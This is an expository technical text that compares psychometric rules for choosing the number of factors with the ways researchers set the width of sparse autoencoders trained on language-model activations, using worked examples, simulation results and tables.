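Nelson and colleagues change the standard TopK SAE in three steps to improve agreement between copies trained from different random starts. AbsTopK keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a training penalty when directions that are likely to be active together are far from perpendicular. iSAE-ME also computes the code in five successive steps instead of one. They trained several copies of each variant with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional data. The real data were activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 40 active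 latents per token, and from DINOv2, an image model. After matching the latents of two copies, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either, so a score of 1 means that both copies activated the same latents.

| Variant | Synthetic data, agreement | Pythia-160M, agreement | DINOv2, agreement | Pythia-160M, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
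| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data the gain is very large, but the comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage. The true codes were positive and negative equally often, so a TopK SAE, which has no negative activations, would have needed 8,192 latents to represent the 4,096 directions. It had only 4,096.

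On Pythia-160M, the TopK score of 0.398 corresponds to about 23 shared latents out of 40. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Adding the penalty for directions that are far from perpendicular, which the theory recommends, then lowers it to about 28, though the penalty does help on DINOv2. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error on both real data sets but is the least consistent between runs. Of the two versions of the identifiable SAE, iSAE is more stable than TopK on real activations but has a slightly larger error, while iSAE-ME has a smaller error but is less stable.

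To find the source of the disagreement, Nelson and colleagues discarded the trained encoders and computed codes from the learned dictionaries with a standard sparse-coding algorithm. On the simpler of their two synthetic data sets, the one in the table, this raised the agreement of AbsTopK from 0.487 to 0.914. The dictionaries there were good, but the one-step encoder was too crude to use them. On Pythia-160M, the same substitution lowered agreement from 0.631 to 0.398. Perhaps the dictionaries learned from Pythia leave many near-ties between codes, which two similarly trained encoders tend to break in the same way and a general-purpose algorithm does not. With the iSAE penalty, the algorithm's agreement rose to 0.472, so the penalty seems to make the dictionary less ambiguous, even though the trained encoders don't benefit on this model. For the five-step encoder, Nelson and colleagues blame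 the optimization, since the encoder's low error shows that it is flexible enough.

Greater agreement also did little to make the SAEs more useful. Nelson and colleagues tested how well the latents from Pythia-160M could detect concepts chosen in advance. All four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with the ordinary TopK SAE scoring slightly higher than the others.

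## How are the number of factors and the number of latents chosen in practice?

A factor analyst has to decide how many factors to keep before rotating them, and psychometricians have published more than a dozen rules for choosing the number. *Factor Retention Revised* (Goretzko, 2020) reviewed 304 factor analyses published in two assessment journals between 2007 and 2017. Analysts used Kaiser's rule in 55.6% of them, the scree test in 46.4% and parallel analysis in 42.1%, and some used more than one. Simulations since the 1980s have shown that Kaiser's rule is the least accurate of the three. Keeping too few factors merges distinct abilities, while keeping too many produces minor factors that rest on one or two tests.

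People who train SAEs have far fewer rules to choose from. They mostly set the width by convention and by what they can afford.

### Rules based on eigenvalues

Most retention rules start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix S. An eigenvalue η (eta) is a number that satisfies

Sv = ηv

for some vector v that is not all zeros. The entries of v are the weights that combine the tests into a principal component, and when v has length one, η is that component's variance. Each test has a variance of 1 in standard units, so the eigenvalues for ten tests add up to 10. Suppose that about 200 people take ten tests and the eigenvalues are

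3.10, 1.60, 1.12, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.28

The first component then accounts for 31% of the variance, the second for 16% and the third for 11%.

In 1960 Kaiser, building on earlier work by Louis Guttman, proposed keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. Here the rule keeps three factors. The argument is sound for a whole population, where the eigenvalues for unrelated tests would all be exactly 1. In a sample, some correlations differ from zero by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1 and others below. Goretzko simulated 1,000 data sets of ten unrelated variables, and the five largest eigenvalues averaged 1.36, 1.25, 1.16, 1.09 and 1.02. Kaiser's rule would typically keep five factors in data that contain none. The rule remains the default in SPSS, a statistics program that many psychologists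 use.

In Raymond Cattell's scree test (1966), the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the "elbow" where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the factors before it. Even experts often disagree about such plots. In the example, the drops between successive eigenvalues are 1.50, 0.48, 0.22 and then about 0.10 each, so one reader might see the elbow after the first factor and another after the third.

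Formulas can replace judging the bend by eye, but they can give different answers. The acceleration factor finds the sharpest bend and keeps the factors before it. The bend is largest at the second eigenvalue, where it is 3.10 − 2 × 1.60 + 1.12 = 1.02, so this method keeps only the first factor. Optimal coordinates tests each factor by drawing a line from the last eigenvalue through the one just after the factor's own, and keeps the factor if its eigenvalue lies above the line. The third eigenvalue, 1.12, is above the line's value of 1.00, but the fourth, 0.90, is slightly below the line's value of 0.904, so this method keeps three factors.

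### Comparing the data with noise

John Horn's parallel analysis (1965) corrects Kaiser's rule for sampling error. The analyst generates many random data sets with as many people and variables as the real one but no factors, and averages their first eigenvalues, their second eigenvalues, and so on. The analyst keeps each factor whose eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding average. If the random averages in the example are 1.35, 1.24 and 1.15, parallel analysis keeps two factors instead of the three kept by Kaiser's rule, because the third eigenvalue is only 1.12. In Horn's own illustration, which had 65 variables and 297 people, sixteen eigenvalues were above 1 but only nine were above those of random data.

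Many analysts now use the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead of the average, which makes the test stricter. Some shuffle the real scores instead of generating new ones, so the comparison data keep any skew in the originals.

The random eigenvalues approach 1 as the sample grows. With 2,000 people, the third random eigenvalue would be about 1.05, and parallel analysis would keep the third factor if its eigenvalue were still 1.12. So whether parallel analysis keeps a weak factor depends partly on how many people took the tests.

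Parallel analysis is also too strict about later factors when the first one is large. The ten eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a first eigenvalue of 3.10 leaves an average of 0.77 for the other nine, while a first eigenvalue of 1.35 in random data leaves an average of 0.96. The second real factor therefore has to exceed a benchmark from data with no strong first factor to reduce the remaining variance. Strictly speaking, a comparison with random data can only test whether there are any factors at all.

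The next eigenvalue sufficiency test (NEST) deals with this by changing the comparison at each step. As *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) explains, the analyst first compares the largest eigenvalue with those of data without factors. If it passes, the analyst generates data from a one-factor model and checks whether the second real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalues from the simulated data. The process stops at the first eigenvalue that fails. In *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, Caron (2025) found that NEST was the most accurate of five rules across 360 simulated scenarios, with parallel analysis second.

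The comparison data method, which John Ruscio and Brendan Roche introduced in 2012, also simulates data with known numbers of factors. It starts with one factor, then tries two, and so on, each time adjusting the simulated data to match the observed correlations as closely as that number of factors allows. It stops when adding a factor no longer brings the simulated eigenvalues noticeably closer to the real ones.

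### Judging what the factors leave over

Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) test looks at the correlations that remain after the analyst removes components. For each number of components x, it computes

MAPₓ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ r²ₓᵢⱼ / (p(p − 1))

where p is the number of variables and rₓᵢⱼ is the correlation between variables i and j after removing the first x components. The analyst keeps the number of components that makes this average smallest. The average falls as long as each component removes something that many tests share. It rises once a component mostly removes variance specific to a few tests, because this creates new correlations among the remainders.

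Suppose that ten tests share one factor and every pair correlates at 0.30. The average squared correlation is 0.09 with no components removed and falls to 0.012 when the first is removed. If the second component contrasts five of the tests with the other five, removing it too raises the average to 0.028, so MAP correctly keeps one component. Velicer designed MAP for principal components, and Goretzko doesn't recommend it for the common factor model.

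Another approach is to fit models with one, two and three factors and compare their fit. Chi-square (χ²) measures the gap between the covariances in the sample and those that a model implies. More factors always reduce it, so the analyst needs a reason to stop. In the ten-test example, there are 55 variances and covariances to explain. Two factors use 29 free parameters and three use 37. Suppose that χ² is 60 with two factors and 25 with three. The usual rules then disagree:

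- The likelihood-ratio test rejects two factors, because with 26 degrees of freedom (55 − 29) a correct model would give a χ² above 38.9 only 5% of the time. It accepts three, for which the limit is 28.9.
- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 2 points of χ² per parameter. The third factor costs 16 and saves 35, so it stays.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges the natural logarithm of the sample size, or 5.3 for 200 people. The third factor now costs 42 and saves 35, so it goes.

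A fourth option uses the root mean squared error of approximation,

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(n − 1)))

where df is the number of degrees of freedom and n the number of people. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* keeps an extra factor if it lowers this figure by at least 0.015. In the example it falls from 0.081 to 0.044, so the third factor stays.

Sample size affects all of these methods to some degree. The likelihood-ratio test will reject almost any simple model if the sample is large enough, because no simple model is exactly true. Cross-validation is a more direct method. The analyst estimates each factor model on nine-tenths of the people, uses it to predict the remaining people's score on each test from their other scores, and repeats this until each tenth has been held out once. The analyst then chooses the number of factors with the smallest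 prediction error.

### Networks and trained classifiers

Exploratory graph analysis treats the variables as a network. It computes the partial correlation between each pair of variables, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the others, and uses a penalty to set small ones to zero. A clustering algorithm then groups variables that are strongly connected to each other. The number of groups is the estimated number of factors.

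Goretzko's factor forest instead learns the rule from examples. He simulated 500,000 data sets with one to eight factors, 4 to 80 variables and 200 to 1,000 people. From each he computed 181 characteristics, most of them summaries of the correlation matrix such as its eigenvalues. He then trained a machine-learning model made of many small decision trees to predict the true number of factors from these characteristics. In a test on 3,204 kinds of data, with 500 data sets of each kind, the model was right 92.9% of the time, more often than parallel analysis, comparison data, Kaiser's rule or a modern version of it. After further tuning, and with estimates from three of those methods as extra inputs, the model reached 99.3% accuracy on new simulated data.

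Later classifiers need less computation or simpler inputs. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023), in *The comparison data forest*, combined the approach with comparison data to reduce computation. Guo and Qin (2026), in *Factor retention in exploratory factor analysis based on LSTM*, trained a neural network that takes the eigenvalues as a sequence. Its accuracy was on average 48.5% higher, in relative terms, than that of the comparison data forest, parallel analysis and the modern Kaiser rule.

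These figures are impressive, but the researchers simulated the test data with the same kind of program that produced the training examples. A classifier trained on one to eight factors also cannot give an estimate of 20. When the test data also have one to eight factors, this limit gives it an advantage over rules that can make large errors.

### How accurate the rules are

William Zwick and Velicer's 1986 study did the most to discredit Kaiser's rule. They started from 48 correlation matrices with known numbers of components and drew ten samples from each, five at each of two sample sizes. Parallel analysis and MAP were generally the most accurate. The scree test was often right but less consistent, and Maurice Bartlett's chi-square test was less accurate and less consistent than the scree test. Kaiser's rule tended to keep far too many components. In an earlier simulation by Zwick and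 Velicer, adding variables made the scree test and MAP more accurate but made Kaiser's rule much worse.

Since then, the advice has become more conditional. Max Auerswald and Morten Moshagen showed in 2019 that the accuracy of parallel analysis depends on the version used, and proposed combining several rules. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025), a review of simulation studies, gives different advice for different kinds of data and recommends more care with simple heuristics.

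The best method also depends on the type of variable. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* simulated questionnaire items with only a few possible answers, and found cross-validation and a Bayesian form of factor analysis particularly effective. *Neues zum Faktorenzahlproblem*, a German dissertation, found NEST most accurate for yes-or-no items when it used correlations designed for such items, but only with samples of about 500.

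The number of variables is the condition most relevant to SAEs, and most classic simulations used no more than a few dozen. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026), which compares 15 methods, describes choosing the number of factors as especially difficult when the model is large. Chen, D'hondt and colleagues, in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, give an example in which the standard rules fail badly.

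Chen and colleagues simulated large online exams with 300 to 800 right-or-wrong items, 300 to 800 people and one to eight abilities. The probability of a right answer rose along an S-shaped curve with a weighted sum of the person's abilities. Each item depended on a single ability in one version of the exams and on all of them in the other. Up to 90% of the answers were missing, as happens when each person receives a different selection of items. They tested the rules on 720,000 data sets.

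| Rule | Correct, one ability per item | Correct, all abilities per item | Average error, one ability per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | 0% | 0% | +162.1 |
| Parallel analysis | 0.5% | 5.6% | +89.2 |
| Scree, fitted line | 1.0% | 6.0% | +28.7 |
| Scree, sharpest bend | 30.8% | 36.6% | −2.9 |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 11.9% | 11.7% | −3.3 |
| Minimum average partial | 71.3% | 81.1% | −0.6 |
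| Boosted decision trees | 78.2% | 87.1% | +0.1 |

Parallel analysis, the standard recommendation for decades, overestimated the number of abilities by 89 on average. Missing answers are part of the problem, since with 300 people and 90% of answers missing at random, only about three people answer both items of a typical pair. But a fifth of the data sets were complete, and parallel analysis was right so rarely that it must have failed on nearly all of those too. A more likely cause is that Chen and colleagues used tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the continuous abilities behind two sets of right-or-wrong answers correlate. These are noisier than ordinary correlations. If the random comparison data lack this extra noise, the real eigenvalues will exceed the random ones even where there is no factor.

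Exploratory graph analysis produced no answer for 95% of the data sets in the first version and 87% in the second, so its figures cover only the few remaining data sets. MAP did much better but tended to keep too few factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, a simulation with three true factors, also found that MAP kept too few with yes-or-no items, almost one too few on average.

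The boosted trees, whose inputs included the other rules' estimates, did best. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on complete data but fell to around 10% when 90% of the answers were missing. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, since each number of abilities from one to eight was equally common.

Across these studies, Kaiser's rule consistently keeps too many factors, and the problem gets worse with more variables. The sharpest-bend version of the scree test and MAP usually keep too few. Parallel analysis may miss weak factors when a strong one is present, and it keeps far too many factors if the random data don't match the noise in the real data.

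### Setting the width of an SAE

The most common way to choose an SAE's width is to multiply the number of entries in the activation vector by a round number called the expansion factor. The Qwen-Scope SAEs described earlier use 16 or 64. Researchers also use this convention for other kinds of networks. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) uses an expansion factor of 16 and an average of 32 active latents for BatchTopK SAEs trained on networks that outline tumors and anatomical structures in brain scans.

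Ahmed and colleagues justify their width by reporting that smaller dictionaries produced broader latents that were harder to interpret, while larger ones produced latents with more specific meanings but encouraged feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent. They were judging which latents are most useful to look at, much as a psychologist prefers factors that make sense. They used the same expansion factor of 16 for SAEs on adults with tumors, children with tumors, patients from sub-Saharan Africa and healthy adults, although networks trained on these four groups need not contain equally many features. Researchers also dispute whether any network has a definite number of features.

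Computation is the other main consideration. The encoder computes a value for every latent on every token, so doubling the width roughly doubles the computation per token. A wider SAE also needs more training tokens. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the number needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Ten times as many latents would therefore take about four times as many tokens and about 40 times as much computation.

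The same study made scaling laws a standard way to plan SAE training. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predicts the error of a larger one. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error as the sum of two parts. One part falls as a power of the width, and falls faster when more latents may be active. The other depends only on the number of active latents, so extra width cannot remove it. Also in 2024, a team at Anthropic used scaling laws to divide its computing budget between width and training steps for SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents.

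A trainer can use a scaling law to find the width that gives the lowest error for a given compute budget, but a larger budget always leads to a wider dictionary, so the budget in effect determines the number of latents. Gao and colleagues doubted that this was a principled way to choose. A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from, which makes reconstruction easier, so its lower error doesn't mean that its latents are better.

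Some trainers plot reconstruction error against width and stop where the curve flattens. This is a form of Cattell's scree test, but a power law has no natural elbow, so the elbow's location depends on the largest width tried. Suppose that the part of the error that depends on width falls as the width to the power −0.25, and that the trainer picks the elbow by drawing a straight line between the two ends of the curve and finding the point farthest below it. With widths from 4,000 to 64,000, the elbow is at about 20,000. Extending the same curve to 1,024,000 moves it to about 140,000.

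Publishers of SAE collections often release several widths and let users choose. For some layers, Gemma Scope offers widths from 16,384 latents to about a million. This lets researchers compare coarse and fine descriptions of the same layer, but a later study may use a particular width only because it was available for download.

### Choosing the shortest description

The closest SAE equivalent of an information criterion comes from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied it to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), and call the result MDL-SAEs. They treat an SAE as a way to transmit activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to state which latent it is and how strongly it is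 active. If the dictionary has M latents and each strength takes b bits, a simple scheme needs about

L0 × (log₂M + b)

bits per token. A wider dictionary may need fewer active latents, but it takes more bits to say which ones they are.

Suppose that three SAEs reconstruct equally well and that b is 8. The first has 16,384 latents, 100 of them active, and needs 100 × (14 + 8) = 2,200 bits. The second has 65,536 latents, 80 of them active, and needs 1,920 bits. The third has 1,048,576 latents, 75 of them active, and needs 2,100 bits. The principle leads to the second because it needs the fewest bits, whereas choosing the lowest L0 would lead to the third. Counting bits therefore gives the trainer a reason to stop widening the dictionary before the budget runs out, which neither scaling laws nor elbows provide.

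David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso object that the method needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Cutting the second SAE's active latents from 80 to 40 would shrink the description to 960 bits but worsen the reconstruction, which the formula does not measure. By the formula alone, an SAE with no active latents would be best, because it needs no bits. To compare widths fairly, the trainer has to train several SAEs at each width and adjust L0 until their errors match. The trainer also has to choose the level of error at which to match them, and a different level could favor a different width.

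BIC doesn't have this problem because the factor model assumes a distribution for the unique parts, which puts poor fit and extra parameters in the same units. An SAE has no such distribution for its residual. A trainer could add one, for example by assuming a certain amount of noise in every activation, but the number of latents chosen would then depend largely on that amount. Assuming less noise would justify using more latents to describe fine detail.

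The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. This hardly matters at ordinary widths. With a billion training tokens, the usual approximation behind BIC assigns about 15 bits to each parameter. An additional latent on a layer with 4,096 activations has 8,193 parameters, so it adds about 122,000 bits. If it is active on two million tokens, it only has to save about 0.06 bits on each to offset that. The omission becomes serious at extreme widths. If each of the billion tokens had its own latent, identifying the latent for a token would take only 30 bits, but the dictionary would be as large as the data.

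### Which rules have an SAE counterpart

The table lists the closest SAE practice for each retention rule, which in several cases does not serve to choose the width.

| Retention rule | Closest SAE practice |
|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | None for width; the JumpReLU penalty sets a similar minimum for single activations |
| Scree test | Elbow in the curve of reconstruction error |
| Parallel analysis | Comparison with SAEs on randomized networks or data, as a test of latents |
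| Minimum average partial | None |
| AIC and BIC | Minimum description length |
| Cross-validation | Reconstruction error on new tokens |
| NEST, comparison data, trained classifiers | None for real activations |
| Exploratory graph analysis | None |

Applying the eigenvalue rules directly to activations would not help, because they cannot yield more components than there are activation dimensions. Exploratory graph analysis has the same limit, because it sorts the variables into groups.

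Parallel analysis would also lose most of its advantage over Kaiser's rule. With a billion independent tokens, the largest eigenvalue of 4,096 unrelated activations would be only about 1.004. Dependence between neighboring tokens makes the effective sample smaller, but sampling error would still be tiny. Cross-validation fails to limit the width for a similar reason. In a sample of 200 people, extra factors soon fit noise, and predictions for new people get worse. With billions of tokens, a wider SAE usually reconstructs activations better on new text as well as on its training text.

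The idea behind MAP might transfer more easily, since it tests whether the residual still contains anything that the variables share. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 performs much worse without the SAE's residual, which suggests that even 16 million latents miss a good deal. But structure in the residual could mean that the dictionary is too narrow, L0 is too low or the encoder is too simple, and MAP can't distinguish between these explanations.

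The most accurate retention rules depend on simulated data with a known number of factors. Psychometricians can generate such data because they have an explicit model of how factors produce test scores, and because simulations with one to eight factors cover much of what they see in practice. SAE researchers can also simulate sparse features, but they would have to assume how many features a language model has, how often each is active and which ones occur together. A classifier trained on those simulations would return answers in the range the researchers had assumed.

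## Is there a correct dictionary size?

Many psychometricians doubt that real test scores, unlike simulated ones, have a true number of factors. Researchers who train SAEs have similarly come to doubt that there is a correct width. If there is no correct number, the analyst has to decide what the components are for, and whether keeping too few would do more harm than keeping too many.

### The case against a true number

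Two tests can correlate slightly for reasons unrelated to the abilities under study. If two reading tests both use passages about sport, people who follow sport do a little better on both. Psychometricians call such influences minor factors. Each explains very little, but there is no obvious end to the list. Lloyd Humphreys suggested in 1964 that the number of factors is probably infinite. In 1966 Cattell, who introduced the scree test, argued that there must be many more factors than variables if the common factor model is right at all. As Preacher and colleagues recount, he concluded that analysts should ask how many factors are worth keeping, rather than how many there are. His claim that factors outnumber variables resembles the superposition hypothesis, the usual reason for training wide SAEs.

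Robert MacCallum and Ledyard Tucker showed in 1991 that, because of minor factors, a model with a few major factors would not reproduce the correlations exactly even if the analyst tested everyone in the population. Some of the misfit in any study therefore does not come from sampling. MacCallum, Michael Browne and Li Cai later added that test scores rarely rise in a straight line with a factor and that loadings are rarely the same for every person. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly called the exercise "a failure at the outset" if the goal is to guess the true model.

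Some methodologists think there is a true number of factors but that no finite sample could reveal it. Others think the number doesn't matter, because factor models only need to describe and predict.

### Choosing a number for a purpose

Preacher and colleagues agree that looking for the true number of factors is a mistake, but they think an analyst can still look for the best number for a stated goal. If the goal is closeness to the truth, the best number is the one at which the model fits reasonably well, while one factor fewer fits much worse and one more fits hardly any better. If the goal is generalization, the best number is the one that gives the smallest prediction error in a new sample. For example, a college that uses tests to select students mainly needs good predictions.

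To show why these goals can conflict, Preacher and colleagues use a framework from Cudeck and Henly:

overall error ≈ approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the misfit that would remain if the analyst could fit the model to the whole population. Estimation error arises because the analyst has only a sample and so gets the loadings slightly wrong. Adding a factor reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, because the analyst must estimate more loadings from the same data.

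Suppose that a factor model of ten tests has an approximation error of 0.06 with two factors, 0.02 with three and 0.01 with four. These models have 29, 37 and 44 free parameters. With maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, the average estimation error is roughly the number of free parameters divided by the number of people. The overall errors are as follows.

| People | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors | Saturated model |
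|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 500 | 0.118 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 3,000 | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Two factors predict best with 100 people, three with 500 and four with 1,000, although the tests and the population are the same. The saturated model in the last column has no factors and estimates all 55 variances and covariances separately. It therefore has no approximation error, and it predicts best with 3,000 people.

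Preacher and colleagues tested four retention rules against both goals. They generated 12,000 population correlation matrices for 9, 12 or 15 variables, with one to five major factors that accounted for 60% of the variance. They added minor factors so that no small model was exactly right, and scaled the misfit to a population RMSEA of 0.05. They then drew samples of 100 to 3,000 people.

The most reliable rule for recovering the number of major factors was to keep the fewest factors that put the lower end of the RMSEA confidence interval below 0.05. It rarely kept too many factors, and sample size had little effect on it. AIC did well with 100 people but kept far too many factors with 500 or more. BIC also kept too many in the largest samples, though not as badly.

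To measure generalization, Preacher and colleagues estimated each model on one sample and tested it on another from the same population. With 100 people, the number of factors that predicted best usually equaled the number of major factors. In larger samples it was higher, sometimes much higher. AIC was clearly the best rule for choosing this number, and the others kept too few factors. AIC adds factors as the sample grows, which is correct for an analyst who wants good predictions, although critics had long complained about it.

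Preacher and colleagues also analyzed a questionnaire in which Colorado high school students rated 30 values. Its designers intended it to measure how much students valued three things: academic achievement, social love and independence. On data from 212 students, BIC chose three factors, the ordinary RMSEA rule chose five and AIC chose eight. Seven factors gave the best predictions for the other 213 students. Preacher and colleagues report that the confidence-interval rule favored three, but the lower end of the interval was 0.051 with three factors and 0.044 with four, so applying the rule strictly gives four. When the goals conflict, they recommend the model that generalizes better, as long as it fits acceptably and its factors still make sense.

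### What very large samples change

As the sample grows, estimation error shrinks toward zero and only approximation error remains. Preacher and colleagues therefore expect the two goals to converge in very large samples, where the model closest to the truth should usually also predict best. But in their simulation the number of factors that predicted best kept rising with sample size, and they conclude that with extremely large samples the saturated model would outperform every factor model. So the goals converge on a model that explains nothing, unless the analyst also counts simplicity as part of the goal, as with the RMSEA rules, which divide misfit by the degrees of freedom.

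SAE samples are extremely large by this standard. The Holzinger–Swineford data contain 7,224 scores, and a four-factor model of the 24 tests has 114 free parameters, so there are about 63 scores per parameter. The SAE on Qwen3.5-9B described earlier has about 537 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens with 4,096 activations each, or about 7,600 activations per parameter. By Preacher and colleagues' reasoning, nearly all of its error should be approximation error, which would explain why wider SAEs usually do better on new text as well.

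Reconstruction can keep improving over a wide range of widths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14. The reductions shrank from 18% at the first doubling to 6% at the last, but no width stood out as the place to stop.

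The limit of this process is the SAE's version of the saturated model. Dorrell shows that, in the idealized problem, widening the dictionary keeps refining the latents until every ray of the data (a set of points that differ only in length) has its own latent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, likewise notes that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the language model from it.

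Rare latents still have estimation error. A latent active on one token in 100 million has only about ten examples in a billion tokens, so its direction may be as uncertain as a loading in a small study. Wide dictionaries have many rare latents, and beyond some width, adding more might not improve predictions for new text. But that limit would come from the amount of training data, so more data would raise it.

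A rule that rewards simplicity could in principle give a stopping point that doesn't depend on sample size. The confidence-interval rule did so in the simulation, but Preacher and colleagues had made this easier by generating data with a few major factors separated from many minor ones. If a language model's features range smoothly from common to rare, any cutoff between major and minor features would be arbitrary.

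### Separating new latents from finer versions of old ones

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough SAE might find the "true features" of a language model. Leask and colleagues later tested a version of this idea. They define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into simpler ones). If a wide SAE contained all the latents of a narrow one plus some new ones, training wider SAEs might bring us closer to such a set.

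Leask and colleagues use a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. For each latent in the larger SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, they count the latent as novel. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually improves its reconstructions, which suggests that it lacked the information they carry. If the similarity is above 0.7, adding the latent usually makes reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. These latents, called reconstruction latents, have to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Since one latent can resemble several others, they link all similar pairs and swap each linked group as a whole.

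Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. Little of this can be training noise, since 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same width. One of the unmatched latents is active on the phrase "make sure," and the most similar directions in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

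The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, as Cattell would have expected. But the larger one also had 879 reconstruction latents, and swapping these in for old latents reduced L0 on average. Some of them were similar to several old latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active for a blue square. The nine latents contain no more information than the six, but they are sparser.

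The share of latents that count as novel depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 after looking at how latents affected reconstruction. A latent that blends three perpendicular old directions equally has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it adds nothing new. On Gemma 2 2B, where they compared SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the best threshold was 0.4.

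### Breaking latents down

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions. This meta-SAE approximates each direction using a few meta-latents. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active per direction, to their GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The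 meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so many of the wide SAE's latents were in effect combinations of a narrow SAE's latents.

Psychometricians do something similar when they analyze the correlations among oblique factors to find broader, second-order factors. Second-order factors are based on which factors tend to be high in the same people, whereas meta-latents are based on which latents have similar decoder directions.

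This evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, so the parts it found do not fully account for the Einstein direction. A language model could also have a real feature for Einstein that a meta-SAE would still decompose, because the model stores it near its features for scientists and Germany, which it uses in similar ways.

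Leask and colleagues conclude, much as Preacher and colleagues do for factors, that no single width is right and that researchers should try several and pick the one that suits their task. How much this helps depends on the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested how well a few latents can detect given concepts in Gemma 2 9B, and reports that width hardly mattered in SAEs with up to a million latents, with narrower ones very slightly better. On GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that the best width for detecting a concept varied between data sets. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, wider SAEs generally did worse.

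### Keeping too few components

Suppose that three verbal tests and three speed tests each have a loading of 0.7 on their own factor, and that the two factors correlate at 0.3. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.49 and tests of different kinds at 0.15. If the analyst keeps only one factor, the least-squares solution gives all six tests a loading of 0.53, which implies a correlation of 0.28 for every pair and is wrong for all of them. This factor is a mixture of verbal ability and speed, and represents neither correctly, because the two abilities are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the best single factor would represent one of them correctly and ignore the other.

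In 1996, James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch compared estimated loadings with true ones in simulated data and found that keeping too few factors caused considerable error in the loadings of the remaining ones. Joseph Fava and Wayne Velicer compared people's factor scores from solutions with the right and wrong numbers of factors, and also found that keeping too few did more damage than keeping too many.

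Narrow SAEs merge features in much the same way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study SAEs with fewer latents than there are features in the data. The simplest case has one latent and two features with perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly at the first feature misses the second on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent tilts 17 degrees toward the second feature, it does slightly worse on the 30% and much better on the 10%, and the error falls to 0.07. Minimizing the error therefore produces a latent that represents neither feature correctly, an effect the paper calls feature hedging.

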